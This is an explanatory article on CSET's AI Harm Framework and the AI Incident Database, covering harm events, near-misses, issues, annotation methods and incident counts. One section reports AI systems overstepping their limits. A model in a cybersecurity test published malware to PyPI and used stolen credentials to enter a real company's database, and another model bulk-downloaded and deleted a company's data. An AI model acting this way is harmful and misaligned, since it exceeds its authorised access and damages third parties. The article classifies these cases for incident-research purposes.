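# Harm events, near-misses and issues in CSET's AI Harm Framework

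## What the framework is and how it defines AI harm

The CSET AI Harm Framework is a set of definitions for deciding whether an artificial intelligence system has harmed someone or something, and for recording the answer so that others can compare it with theirs. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set it out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* while working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. The framework covers both actual and possible harm. When CSET applied it, annotators placed injuries, financial losses and physical damage on one of three levels, according to whether the harm occurred, nearly occurred or could plausibly occur later. The levels do not measure how severe the harm was or would have been, which Hoffmann and Frase left for later work.

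### The database and the counting problem

CSET took its cases from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profit groups, launched the database in November 2020 and took the idea from similar databases in aviation, according to the AIID's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it, and Frase has since joined its board, according to the AIID's *About* page. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the editors either add it to an existing numbered incident or open a new one. By June 2023 the AIID held more than 2,500 reports on over 540 incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) put the number of incidents above 1,200.

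Most of this material comes from the press, which limits what the database can be used to show. In March 2023, English-language articles made up more than 99 percent of the reports. Hoffmann and Frase therefore expect the AIID to undercount incidents outside English-speaking countries and to favour newsworthy ones. They also expect it to miss much of what goes wrong before deployment, since developers rarely publish how they built their systems. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, had already noted that the data was skewed because people at the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of it early on, which helps explain why Google, Facebook and Amazon ranked among the most-reported companies. An entry also does not establish that its facts are true, because the AIID's editors record public allegations and do not rule on every factual claim (Atherton and McGregor,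 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

The AIID was one of several such collections in 2023. Another was the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), and the OECD had just announced its own monitor. Both the AIID and AIAAIC showed incidents rising steeply, but their totals differed substantially. Hoffmann and Frase thought this was probably because the two collections had different ideas of what counts as an AI harm and gathered cases differently, but the totals alone didn't show how much each difference contributed. The unit of counting also varies within the AIID. Hoffmann notes that one incident number may refer to a single event or to a series of related events that a journalist combined into one story.

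In July 2021, CSET published its first taxonomy (a fixed set of fields for classifying incidents) on the AIID's site. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET worked on it with the AIID's Sean McGregor, and Georgetown students filled in the fields. The site has 100 of these annotations. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists the fields, which included one for whether harm had occurred or narrowly failed to occur and another for severity. The severity grades applied to both kinds of case, so "moderate" covered people who were injured and people who nearly were. An annotator could give a near-miss and an accident the same severity, and readers could then distinguish them only by the first field.

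The 2023 framework kept the assessment of whether harm occurred but left out how severe it was. CSET says it learned which elements an AI harm needs, and where its own definitions were too loose, from a year of annotating about 100 AIID incidents. It also talked to other organizations doing similar work, including the OECD and the US standards agency NIST.

### Four elements, all required

Under CSET's framework, an AI harm has four required elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, a direct link between the harm and a system's behaviour, and a system that counts as AI.

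The entity can be almost anything that can be harmed, such as a person, a group, a company, a product, a government agency or a stretch of coastline. In the framework, an "event" means that harm definitely occurred, and an "issue" means that it did not but reasonably could have. Because both are classed as "AI harm", a count of AI harms can include cases in which nobody has yet been harmed.

Much of the classification depends on whether the AI system is directly linked to the harm. Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events from the system's behaviour to the harm. The system need not be the sole cause, but it must meet what lawyers call a but-for test, meaning the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

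In December 2017 a driverless metro train on a trial run hit a wall at a depot in Delhi. Workshop staff had disabled the brakes for maintenance, which was normal procedure, and nobody tested them before the train left. It went up a ramp for washing, rolled back and struck the boundary wall, according to Business Standard's *Driverless metro train rams into wall during trial run*. No one was hurt. Scroll.in reported that, according to the metro company, a person was operating the train manually when it went to be washed. Hoffmann and Frase find no AI harm because the train would have rolled down the ramp even without the automation. The crash is still in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as *Incident 31*, which illustrates the warning in the database's *CSETv1 Charts* that not every incident it contains meets CSET's definition.

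Three months later, in March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase count this as an AI harm. The system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software failed to determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the software registered a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely, and that investigators found its design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

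Both crashes involved human carelessness, since Tempe police concluded that the Uber operator had been watching a television show. They differ because earlier recognition by the car's software could have saved the pedestrian, whereas no improvement to the train's AI would have restored its brakes.

A system can cause AI harm without malfunctioning. People can use a working system to harm others, as when they make deepfake pornography of someone without consent, or they can make mistakes in operating it. A system that works exactly as intended can also hurt the people it affects. The framework excludes cases where an AI system was present but played no part in the harm. CSET gives the example of a child who dials a random number on a phone with a built-in AI assistant and runs up an expensive call. By contrast, a hiring tool that discriminates because it uses applicants' names to recommend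 candidates clearly meets the test.

The strictness of the test varies with its wording. The report requires that the harm "would not have occurred". The AI Incident Database's (AIID's) *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which defines the fields CSET's annotators filled in, requires them to judge only whether the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently, and lets them answer "maybe" where the link is unclear. This standard is looser, but it may be the only practical one for someone working from news articles. Atherton and McGregor tell the AIID's own editors to ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system.

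In 2019, criminals used a deepfake to take €220,000 from a British firm. A strict reader of "would not have occurred" could doubt that this theft counts, because a gifted human mimic might have managed it too. The AIID's wording leaves little doubt, because without the deepfake the theft would have had to happen some other way.

The definition of the last element, the AI system, can by itself determine whether a case counts as AI harm. For decades doctors estimated kidney function with a standard equation that included a multiplier for race. A 2019 study in the Mass General Brigham health system showed that the equation underestimated the risk to African-American patients, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of Black Americans. Hoffmann and Frase accept that there was harm and that the equation was directly linked to it. They still record no AI harm, because the definition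 they adopted for the AIID covers machine learning and other contemporary AI techniques but excludes statistical and rule-based algorithms. Someone studying algorithms in general could use a broader definition that includes the equation. The patients were harmed under either definition, so a low total of "AI harms" doesn't necessarily mean that algorithms harmed few people.

### Tangible and intangible harm

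The framework divides harm into two kinds, tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, and a third party can observe it as it happens, verify it afterwards and say with certainty whether it occurred. Hoffmann and Frase suggest categories for bodily injury and threats to safety, financial loss, and damage to the natural environment, infrastructure or other property. Tangible harm has no minimum severity. In the version CSET made for the AIID, scraped skin and death both count because the category records only the type of harm.

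Intangible harm, unlike a broken arm, cannot be directly observed, even when its causes and effects can. Hoffmann and Frase use the example of a child who watches a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker can see the video and the child crying, but neither is the harm itself, which could occur without any tears. The suggested categories of intangible harm are detrimental content (such as misinformation and hate speech), bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasion of privacy. The lists for tangible and intangible harm both end with an "other" category because new types of harm keep emerging.

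Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but a single incident can involve both. In 2018 journalists discovered that the Dutch tax authority had used a risk prediction system to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud. The authority stopped their payments and thousands of households fell into debt, a financial loss and therefore a tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families. This differential treatment was an intangible harm, and would have been one even if every family had got its money back. One kind of harm can also lead to the other, as when psychological harm results in a medical bill.

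CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more often about tangible harm. Its annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred.

One example is a Scottish football club that installed an AI-powered camera to follow the ball and broadcast its matches. During a game in October 2020, the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed the action. Some people would call that only a disappointment, while others might say that the fans or the referee were harmed by emotional distress. More facts about the camera would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Hoffmann and Frase report from experience that people agree less about intangible harm than about tangible harm. This is plausible, but they give no rates of agreement, so the size of the difference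 is unclear. Recording the two kinds separately at least keeps disputes about distress from affecting counts of physical injuries.

### From the framework to the AIID taxonomy

The framework is deliberately incomplete. It fixes the four elements and how they fit together, but users must define AI, choose the categories of harm, decide what counts as an entity, and record those choices. Two organisations might still arrive at different totals, but they could trace the difference to a particular definition. CSET calls its own completed version the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* later took ten of its 13 harm categories from this taxonomy and added a five-step severity scale.

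CSET narrowed the framework to fit the AIID. The taxonomy keeps all the tangible categories but has separate categories for only three intangible harms: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and harm to civil liberties, rights or democratic norms. These came up relatively often in the database, interested policymakers, and were easier to assess than most. Psychological harm has no category of its own, so any distress the referee felt would not be recorded as psychological harm.

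For tangible harm, the taxonomy also requires the entity to be "potentially identifiable", meaning that it must be possible in principle to find out who or what was harmed. Hospital patients who received a wrong cancer diagnosis from a faulty AI tool meet this standard even if no article names them.

For intangible harm, the entity need only be "characterizable", meaning that an annotator can describe the group by something its members share, such as an identity or exposure to the same incident (as with "Twitter users"). CSET uses this looser requirement because hateful content and discrimination often affect groups. Its example is Google's AdSense, which showed ads for criminal-record checks at significantly higher rates on searches for Black-identifying names than on searches for white-identifying names. "People with Black-identifying names" is a characterizable group, which is enough for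 differential treatment. A claim that members of this group lost work because of the ads would be a claim of financial loss, and annotators would need at least one particular person whose loss could be traced.

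## Harm event, near-miss or issue: where the lines fall

The glossary to Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 report distinguishes harm events, in which harm definitely occurred, from harm issues, in which it had only "a reasonable probability" of occurring. It also defines a near-miss as a case in which harm did not occur but the potential for it was imminent. Because near-misses are a subset of issues, the general framework has only two basic levels, events and issues. An organisation that adopts it can choose whether to divide issues by how imminent the harm was.

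CSET's taxonomy for the AIID separates near-misses from issues, giving three levels of tangible harm. A case is a near-miss if harm would have occurred but for "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention". It is an issue if harm was not imminent but could plausibly occur later. In the glossary, "issue" covers both kinds of case. A database with 40 events, 15 near-misses and 20 cases of more distant risk would therefore have 35 issues by the glossary's definition and 20 by the taxonomy's.

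The two definitions of a near-miss also differ slightly. One refers to an imminent potential for harm, which a car creates when it passes a foot from a cyclist, even if it was never going to hit anyone. The other refers to harm that would have occurred without luck, which is harder to establish, and a news article may not give enough detail.

Under the field definitions in the AI Incident Database, CSET's annotators first recorded whether tangible harm occurred and, if not, how imminent it was, ignoring whether AI was involved and whether anyone identifiable was harmed. They assigned the AI harm level after answering those two questions as well. If the Delhi train damaged the wall it hit, the crash would be recorded as tangible harm in the first field but as no AI harm in the last.

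Hoffmann and Frase separate the levels because each has a different use. An issue lets developers and users find a weakness and fix it before it hurts anyone. Events show how well existing precautions work and sometimes reveal harms nobody had anticipated.

### The red light and the snow

The report's main example is a self-driving car whose AI fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. In one version, the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, which is a harm event. In another, the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, which is a near-miss. In the third, no other cars or pedestrians are on or near the junction. Hoffmann and Frase call this an issue because harm is not imminent, but a car that misreads traffic signals could plausibly hurt someone later.

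The software fails in the same way each time, and the level depends only on the outcome. The levels don't rank cases by seriousness, because the level doesn't depend on how bad the injury was or could have been. If the car had grazed the pedestrian's elbow, the case would be a harm event, while a car that narrowly missed killing a family would still be a near-miss.

An issue need not involve a particular journey. Developers of autonomous vehicles have long worked on "snow-blindness", the tendency of a car's sensors and AI models to perform worse in bad weather, which makes lanes and obstacles harder to detect. Hoffmann and Frase count this as an issue because it could lead to harm in future, and they note that people already drive semi-autonomous cars in all sorts of weather. They use it as an example of a problem that developers can identify during development, training or testing, before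 the risk materialises.

The snow-blindness example fits awkwardly with the framework's rule on entities. An AI harm of any level needs an entity, and for tangible harm the taxonomy requires a specific one that is at least potentially identifiable. Nobody can identify the driver who will skid into a snowbank next winter. If annotators applied the rule strictly, many issues, including the empty junction, would not count as AI harms. The examples make sense only if an issue can have a less specific entity, such as future road users.

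### No levels for intangible harm

The general framework distinguishes events from issues for both tangible and intangible harm, but CSET's taxonomy for the AIID does so only for tangible harm. After reviewing many incidents, Hoffmann and Frase decided not to separate intangible events from issues, because the distinction was less clear than for tangible harm and the reports in the database often lacked the detail needed to make it.

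A near-miss is easier to identify when a car misses a pedestrian than when a website publishes a false story about an ethnic group. An observer can usually tell that the car injured nobody. With the story, perhaps nobody read it, or people read it and did not believe it, or they believed it and treated nobody differently. A reporter is unlikely to know which of these happened, and people would disagree about which of them counts as harm. According to the field definitions, detrimental content is often not harmful in itself but can lead to injury, damage or loss.

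As a result, a single assessment can mix harm with risk. Hoffmann and Frase describe one case, in which scientists extracted training images from image-generating models, as a *potential* violation of the privacy and data protection rights of the people pictured. Because the framework has no separate level for potential intangible harm, an annotator has to either include such a case alongside actual violations or leave it out.

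The wording of the database's fields does not fully settle whether a recorded intangible harm occurred or was only a risk. One field's question covers intangible harm "or risk of harm", but its definition covers only harm that occurred. The instructions for discrimination are stricter, and annotators should answer yes only if there is clear evidence that it happened. A total for intangible harm could therefore combine discrimination that mostly did happen with a good deal of content that only posed a risk, and the total alone wouldn't show this.

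### Is an empty junction a near-miss?

The near-miss definition has a problem even for tangible harm. When a car runs a red light and the junction happens to be empty, harm is also avoided by luck. The case looks like a near-miss under the wording of the 2023 definition, but Hoffmann and Frase call it an issue.

Frase later gave the opposite answer to an almost identical case. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET guide to what mandatory incident reports should contain, describes an autonomous vehicle that fails to stop at a stop sign when "fortunately no other cars were present" and calls this a near-miss. Its definition covers events that could have led to harm but did not, either by chance or because something intercepted the harm.

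The two papers use different tests for a near-miss. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish near-misses from issues by how imminent the harm was. Dixon and Frase distinguish them from hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet resulted in an actual event. A car driving through a stop sign without harming anyone is clearly an event, so under Dixon and Frase's definitions it is a near-miss. In Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 taxonomy, "issue" can cover both standing defects like snow-blindness and individual failures that endangered nobody.

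One way to reconcile the 2023 definition with its own example is to require an exposed entity, meaning that someone or something was in harm's way at the time of the near-miss. We could then consider what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped, but we could not imagine a pedestrian on a road that was empty. This requirement fits the framework, which already requires an entity for any AI harm, and it gives the right answer in all three versions of the red-light example.

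It does not reconcile the two papers, because Dixon and Frase still count a car that endangered nobody at the junction. It also leaves unclear whether anyone is exposed if a pedestrian is thirty metres from the crossing or another car arrives ten seconds later. Hoffmann and Frase's phrase "on or near the intersection" suggests that proximity matters, but they give no distance or time. Annotators would need a rule of thumb, and a newspaper might not report the facts needed to apply it.

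An overview of AI harms on CSET's website uses a different scale, which helps little here because it is better suited to classifying a system than a single event. On that scale, a harm is "probable" when a system is in use and clearly defined entities are currently at risk. A car that misreads red lights puts other road users at risk whenever it is on the road, so the harm is probable whether or not this junction is empty. The scale also usefully separates "implied" harm, where evidence suggests that systems like those in use could cause harm, from "speculative" harm, which depends on systems or conditions that do not exist. The overview's example of speculative harm is an American AI system accidentally launching nuclear weapons, since no AI system controls them.

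The choice of reading could greatly change the counts. Suppose a fleet of cars runs 100 red lights. Ninety of the junctions are empty, nine times somebody gets out of the way, and once a car hits a pedestrian. If a near-miss requires an exposed entity, there are nine near-misses and 90 issues. Under Dixon and Frase's definition, there are 99 near-misses. Both readings give one harm event.

Their larger count is a better measure of how often the software fails, while the smaller one is a better measure of how often people escaped injury. The smaller count also depends on traffic, so near-misses would rise if the company moved the same cars to a busier city, even if the software had not changed. Either count could be useful, as long as it is compared only with counts of the same kind. Mixing the two distorts comparisons more when the numbers are small. Under CSET's first taxonomy, which had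 no separate level for issues, the AI Incident Database lists 15 near-misses, 41 cases of harm and 44 that were unclear. Reclassifying five of those near-misses would reduce their number by a third.

### Who or what prevented the harm

The 2023 definition also counts harm that an "atypical intervention" prevented, but Hoffmann and Frase do not define "atypical". The AIID's editors, Atherton and McGregor, use a different test in their October 2026 guide. They count a case as near harm if the system contributed to a situation that could easily have ended in harm and something outside the system prevented the harm. A case where a built-in safeguard worked as intended does not normally qualify.

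They give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because the safeguard contained the problem. CSET's definition probably leads to the same classifications, because a worker rushing to cut the power is presumably not part of the normal routine, whereas an automatic shutdown is what the designers intended.

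The tests can give different answers when the rescuer is an outsider doing an ordinary job. In another of the guide's examples, a bank employee intervenes when someone is about to send money to a scammer who has used a cloned voice. Atherton and McGregor count this as near harm if the event is documented. But banks train staff to look out for fraud, and if this employee stops two such transfers a week, the intervention is external but hardly atypical. A literal reader of CSET's definition might then record only an issue. That seems wrong, since the victim was moments from losing the money, so "external" is the better test here.

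It has its own difficulty, though, because it is unclear where the system ends. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows as well as software. Suppose the operator in the Uber test car in Tempe had looked up and braked in time. Braking was the operator's job, so the intervention would have been typical, and the operator was arguably part of the system. By either test the case might not be a near-miss, even though the pedestrian would have come within a second or two of death. Dixon and Frase would count it, because they require only that something intercepted the harm, but by the same wording they would presumably also count the robot that shut itself down.

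Cases where a safeguard worked could reasonably count as near-misses. Dixon and Frase want to record near-misses partly because these can reveal what prevented the harm, and a safeguard that worked is good evidence of that. But a well-designed machine may correct itself thousands of times a day, and if each correction counted as a near-miss, the safest machines could have the most recorded near-misses.

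### What the AIID means by "incident" and "issue"

The AIID files cases as either incidents or issues, rather than by CSET's three levels. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm *or near harm* event in which an AI system is implicated, and an issue as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". In practice, editors use "issue" for hazards, vulnerabilities and recurring concerns without a qualifying event. The AIID therefore groups near-misses with accidents, whereas CSET's glossary groups them with issues.

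McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this division in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after two years of running the database. Reports that did not meet the criteria for an incident had piled up in the review queue, although many described real risks. Editors could only classify such a report as an incident or reject it.

One example was a set of at least nine reports about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian, so they had not filed an incident. They could have argued that the system's mere existence affected people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But human guards might impose similar harms without it, so the reports might not meet the requirement that AI make a difference. Filing them as an issue would keep them in the database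 without settling whether they described an incident.

McGregor and colleagues borrowed the idea partly from computer security, which separates a known software flaw from an event where the flaw exposes someone's data. People can fix the flaw before it exposes anything. McGregor and colleagues also pointed to aviation, where databases separate "accidents" from less serious "incidents" by whether there was death, injury or sufficient damage. Aviation is only a partial precedent for CSET's levels, because the amount of damage is a matter of severity.

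The AIID's definition of an issue also includes harm that has occurred but that nobody has detected, whereas CSET's requires that no harm occurred. If a hospital's diagnostic tool has been missing tumours for a year, but researchers have so far shown only that it could miss them, the case would probably be classified as an issue under both definitions today. The CSET classification would be wrong, because harm had already occurred.

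It is also hard to decide whether running a red light at an empty junction is an incident, and an editor could defend either answer. Under the guide, an "unsafe maneuver" by an automated driving system is ordinarily an incident, which seems to include running a red light even when nobody is nearby. But an attempted computer attack counts only if there was a real target for whom harm was credible, which is close to an exposed-entity rule.

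### A test case from 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package during a cybersecurity test. The package went onto PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then it had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model obtained. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said that the model used leaked credentials to get into a real security vendor's database.

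This is straightforward for the AI Incident Database. The guide counts actual unauthorised access as an incident, and the database's *Incident 1628* (2026) lists the unidentified companies among those harmed. CSET's levels are harder to apply. The classification below applies CSET's 2023 definitions to Anthropic's account and is not CSET's own.

The case clearly involved an AI system whose behaviour led to the break-in, and the security company is a specific entity, but it is doubtful whether there was tangible harm. CSET's taxonomy limits tangible harm to physical injury, financial loss and physical damage, and Anthropic's account of the case mentions none of them. An intrusion does not count as tangible harm just because investigators can verify it from computer logs.

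The better argument that it was tangible anyway is based on financial loss. Somebody probably had to investigate the intrusion and replace the credentials, and the taxonomy sets no minimum for financial loss, so evidence that the company paid even a small bill for this would make the case a harm event. A weaker argument is that the taxonomy counts reduced effectiveness as damage to infrastructure, and a security company's systems are arguably less effective while an outsider holds its credentials. This seems a stretch, since it would count every stolen password as physical damage.

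Without that evidence, near-miss is the best fit. The model had working access to a real company's data, so the potential for loss was imminent in the glossary's sense. The danger was also realistic, since in another incident that Anthropic disclosed, a different Claude model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. An annotator who counts an event as a near-miss only if loss *would* have occurred but for luck could still choose "issue", because Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had any goal beyond the exercise. The repository's removal of the package doesn't settle which label applies, since its security systems routinely remove malware and acted after the break-in had become possible.

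The general framework fits the theft of credentials better. Its intangible categories include invasion of privacy, and Hoffmann and Frase also mention harm to intangible property. An organisation using those categories could record the theft as a harm event without having to find a financial loss. CSET's version for the AIID has no separate category for either, so its annotators might record a completed break-in only as a near-miss.

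## How incidents were annotated and what the data show

CSET's annotators filled in the same form for every incident, using published reports about it. For tangible harm, the form starts with the setting and ends with the harm level.

### The questions in order

Annotators answered eight questions about the setting of each incident. Four covered whether the system could move or change physical objects, whether the incident happened in the entertainment industry, whether the reports were only about a study of data, and whether anyone had deployed the system or sold it to users. The other four covered tests by developers or users, in controlled or operational conditions. Annotators used all eight answers to judge whether they would expect harm in such a setting.

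These answers direct annotators' attention to details that matter, but do not determine the harm level. A robot can injure someone more easily than a film recommender can, and a test on a closed track endangers fewer people than one in traffic. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the questions reduced disagreement between annotators.

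Annotators then recorded whether tangible harm occurred and, if it did not, whether it was imminent. Next they decided whether the incident involved an AI system, whether they could link the system directly to the outcome, and whether the harm fell on a specific entity that someone could in principle identify. They could answer "maybe" on the AI system's involvement and its link to the outcome, for instance when a report didn't make clear whether a machine used AI or ordinary automation. Finally, they assigned the harm level based on all four answers.

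For the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, an annotator would record that the system interacts with physical objects and that its developer was testing it in operational conditions. A pedestrian died, so tangible harm occurred. The driving system used AI, its slowness to recognize her contributed directly to her death, and she was a specific person. The annotator would therefore record the final level as a harm event.

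A case can count as tangible harm in the early field without being an AI harm, as the Delhi train crash did, so a total from that field alone would overstate AI harm. But keeping the answers separate lets readers see which element a rejected case lacked.

Annotators assessed intangible harm separately. They recorded whether the incident affected access to critical or public services, violated rights or democratic norms, involved detrimental content, or led to different treatment based on a protected characteristic. A further question covers children, because US federal law protects people from age discrimination only if they are over 40. Annotators then again answered the questions about AI and the direct link, looked for a characterizable group, and decided whether an AI intangible harm had occurred. That decision does not depend on the tangible level, so a case could be a near-miss in one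 assessment and a harm in the other.

### Checks and agreement

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Their classifications then went through peer review, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database calls this process rigorous but warns that mistakes still happen and invites readers to report them.

Neither CSET nor the AIID appears to have published a figure for how often the two annotators agreed. Paeth and colleagues, who include Frase and the AIID's McGregor, say only that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation without removing it. They attribute some of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. The AIID has separate pages for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so someone with the underlying answers could probably calculate an agreement rate.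 But if annotators changed their answers after peer review, that rate would overstate how often they agreed at first.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposed a taxonomy for AI security incidents and measured agreement between its coders at 0.65 to 0.78, which it described as good. The coders disagreed most about how to classify harm. CSET's annotators may well have had the most trouble with this too, although the agreement figures don't apply to CSET's framework because its taxonomy is different.

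### The first 100 incidents

In the first edition, annotators classified 41 cases as harm, 15 as near-misses and 44 as unclear. They had only two definite answers to choose from, so the unclear group probably includes some cases in which harm was never close, as well as cases with too little information to classify.

The severity field had five grades besides "unclear". "Negligible" meant a minor inconvenience or expense that was easy to put right. The definitions of the other four all covered harm that nearly happened:

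| Grade | What it covered, in brief | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage, or nearly | 19 |
| Moderate | People injured but not killed, or nearly injured | 12 |
| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or nearly | 6 |
| Critical | Many people killed, or nearly | Not shown |
| Unclear | | 16 |

Moderate and severe cases add up to 18, but the total doesn't show how many of them hurt anybody. In principle, up to 15 could have been near-misses. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the two fields for each incident.

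The counts also imply that annotators gave at least one fatal incident a lower grade than the definitions require, or marked its severity unclear. Under the definitions, an incident involving a death is severe or critical, and eight incidents involved a death. But the counts add up to 99, so at most one incident can have been critical, and at most seven can have been either severe or critical.

The first edition also recorded types of harm, again including harm that nearly happened. Psychological harm appeared in 18 incidents, one more than harm to physical health or safety. It was the second most common type, after harm to social or political systems, but the second edition has no separate category for it.

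### The second edition

CSET says on its GitHub page for the taxonomy that it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since discontinued the work. Other sources give lower numbers. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 classified incidents in the AIID in 2024, and Hoffmann wrote of "more than 200" in October 2025. Some of CSET's annotations may not have appeared on the public site, but none of these sources explains the difference.

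By any of these figures, most of the database has no CSET annotation. The database now holds about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so even 300 annotated incidents would be less than a fifth. The AIID also hosts several other taxonomies, but none covers the full database, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

There seems to be no published count of harm events, near-misses and issues for the second edition, although distinguishing them was one of its main purposes. The AIID's charts show other fields, such as sector, and compare all annotated incidents with those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. In information and communication, 59 of 82 incidents met that definition, compared with 14 of 16 in law enforcement and 6 of 15 in education.

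The charts don't show which element the other nine education cases lacked. Some may have involved grading formulas or similar tools that CSET does not class as AI.

### What the sample can support

CSET did not choose its incidents at random, and Hoffmann says they were not representative of the AIID at the time. Even if CSET published the share of near-misses among them, it would therefore be a poor estimate of the share in the whole database.

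The database's shortage of reports from before deployment probably limits its coverage of issues more than its other gaps do. Developers find many weaknesses, such as snow-blindness in self-driving cars, during training and testing, and often have no reason to tell a journalist about them. Near-misses are probably underreported too, because a car that almost hits someone is less newsworthy than one that does.

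Incident totals are hard to interpret even when the reports are accurate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count depends on how often people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. A count can rise because more people use chatbots, even if each conversation has become safer.

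They also searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. They estimated that the 12 incidents represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The number of incidents rose sixfold and the number of conversations at least five-thousandfold, though much of the second increase probably reflects a company releasing figures.

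Hoffmann's 2025 study dealt with part of the sampling problem. The annotated cases had suggested six ways AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system causes harm because of where people deploy it. For example, Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched staffing levels to expected customer numbers but left workers with unpredictable hours and pay.

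Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against 200 randomly selected incidents because the original cases were not a random sample and the AIID had grown by more than half since 2023. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output, were the most common mechanism, appearing in 89 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an existing one. One incident could have several mechanisms, so the counts don't add up to 200.

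Given a random sample of that size, AI failures probably play a part in roughly 38 to 51 percent of incidents in the database. The press prefers striking stories, so this range does not extend to AI harm in general. Hoffmann suspects that the press underreports integration harm in particular. The 89 incidents are not necessarily all harm events, because the AIID also includes near-misses, and most of the attacks it records took place in experiments that hurt nobody.

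### Scoring severity

Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread to a later version of the framework. By spread they meant how far a harm reaches, from only people nearby to every user of a social network. They were still working on how to measure both, particularly for intangible harm. The second edition records numbers of deaths and injuries, but according to the AI Incident Database, a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury.

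MIT's AI Incident Tracker has since added severity ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version. A language model, Claude Sonnet, read the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms by category. In a separate step, it rated each harm's severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

In April 2025, when the severity scale ran from 0 to 10, spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. The tracker switched to a scale of 1 to 5 that June and reclassified every incident, according to the AI Incident Tracker (2025) update notes. The 20 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the current ratings, and an error of two points would matter much more on the shorter scale.

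The current version rates each incident separately in every category, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The three categories that do not come from CSET are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and that an article on this will follow. The project's overview says a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

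MIT's scale has no level for near-misses. Its "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a near-miss that hurt nobody would presumably be rated negligible. Hoffmann and Frase cite a real near-miss from 2016, when an Uber in self-driving mode ran a red light and nearly hit another car. Under CSET's first edition, an annotator who thought somebody had almost died could have rated it severe. On MIT's scale it should be negligible for physical harm, the same rating as an incident that put nobody in danger.

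*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a June 2026 export of the tracker's data, which had 1,498 incidents with direct, indirect and inferred ratings for each of ten types of harm. The paper describes the inferred rating as covering harm that the rater infers from the account of the incident, which is different from harm that somebody avoided in a near-miss.

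For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a rating of 5. The 1,166 probably include both incidents in which someone almost sent money to a scammer and incidents in which no money was at stake, and the rating does not distinguish between them.

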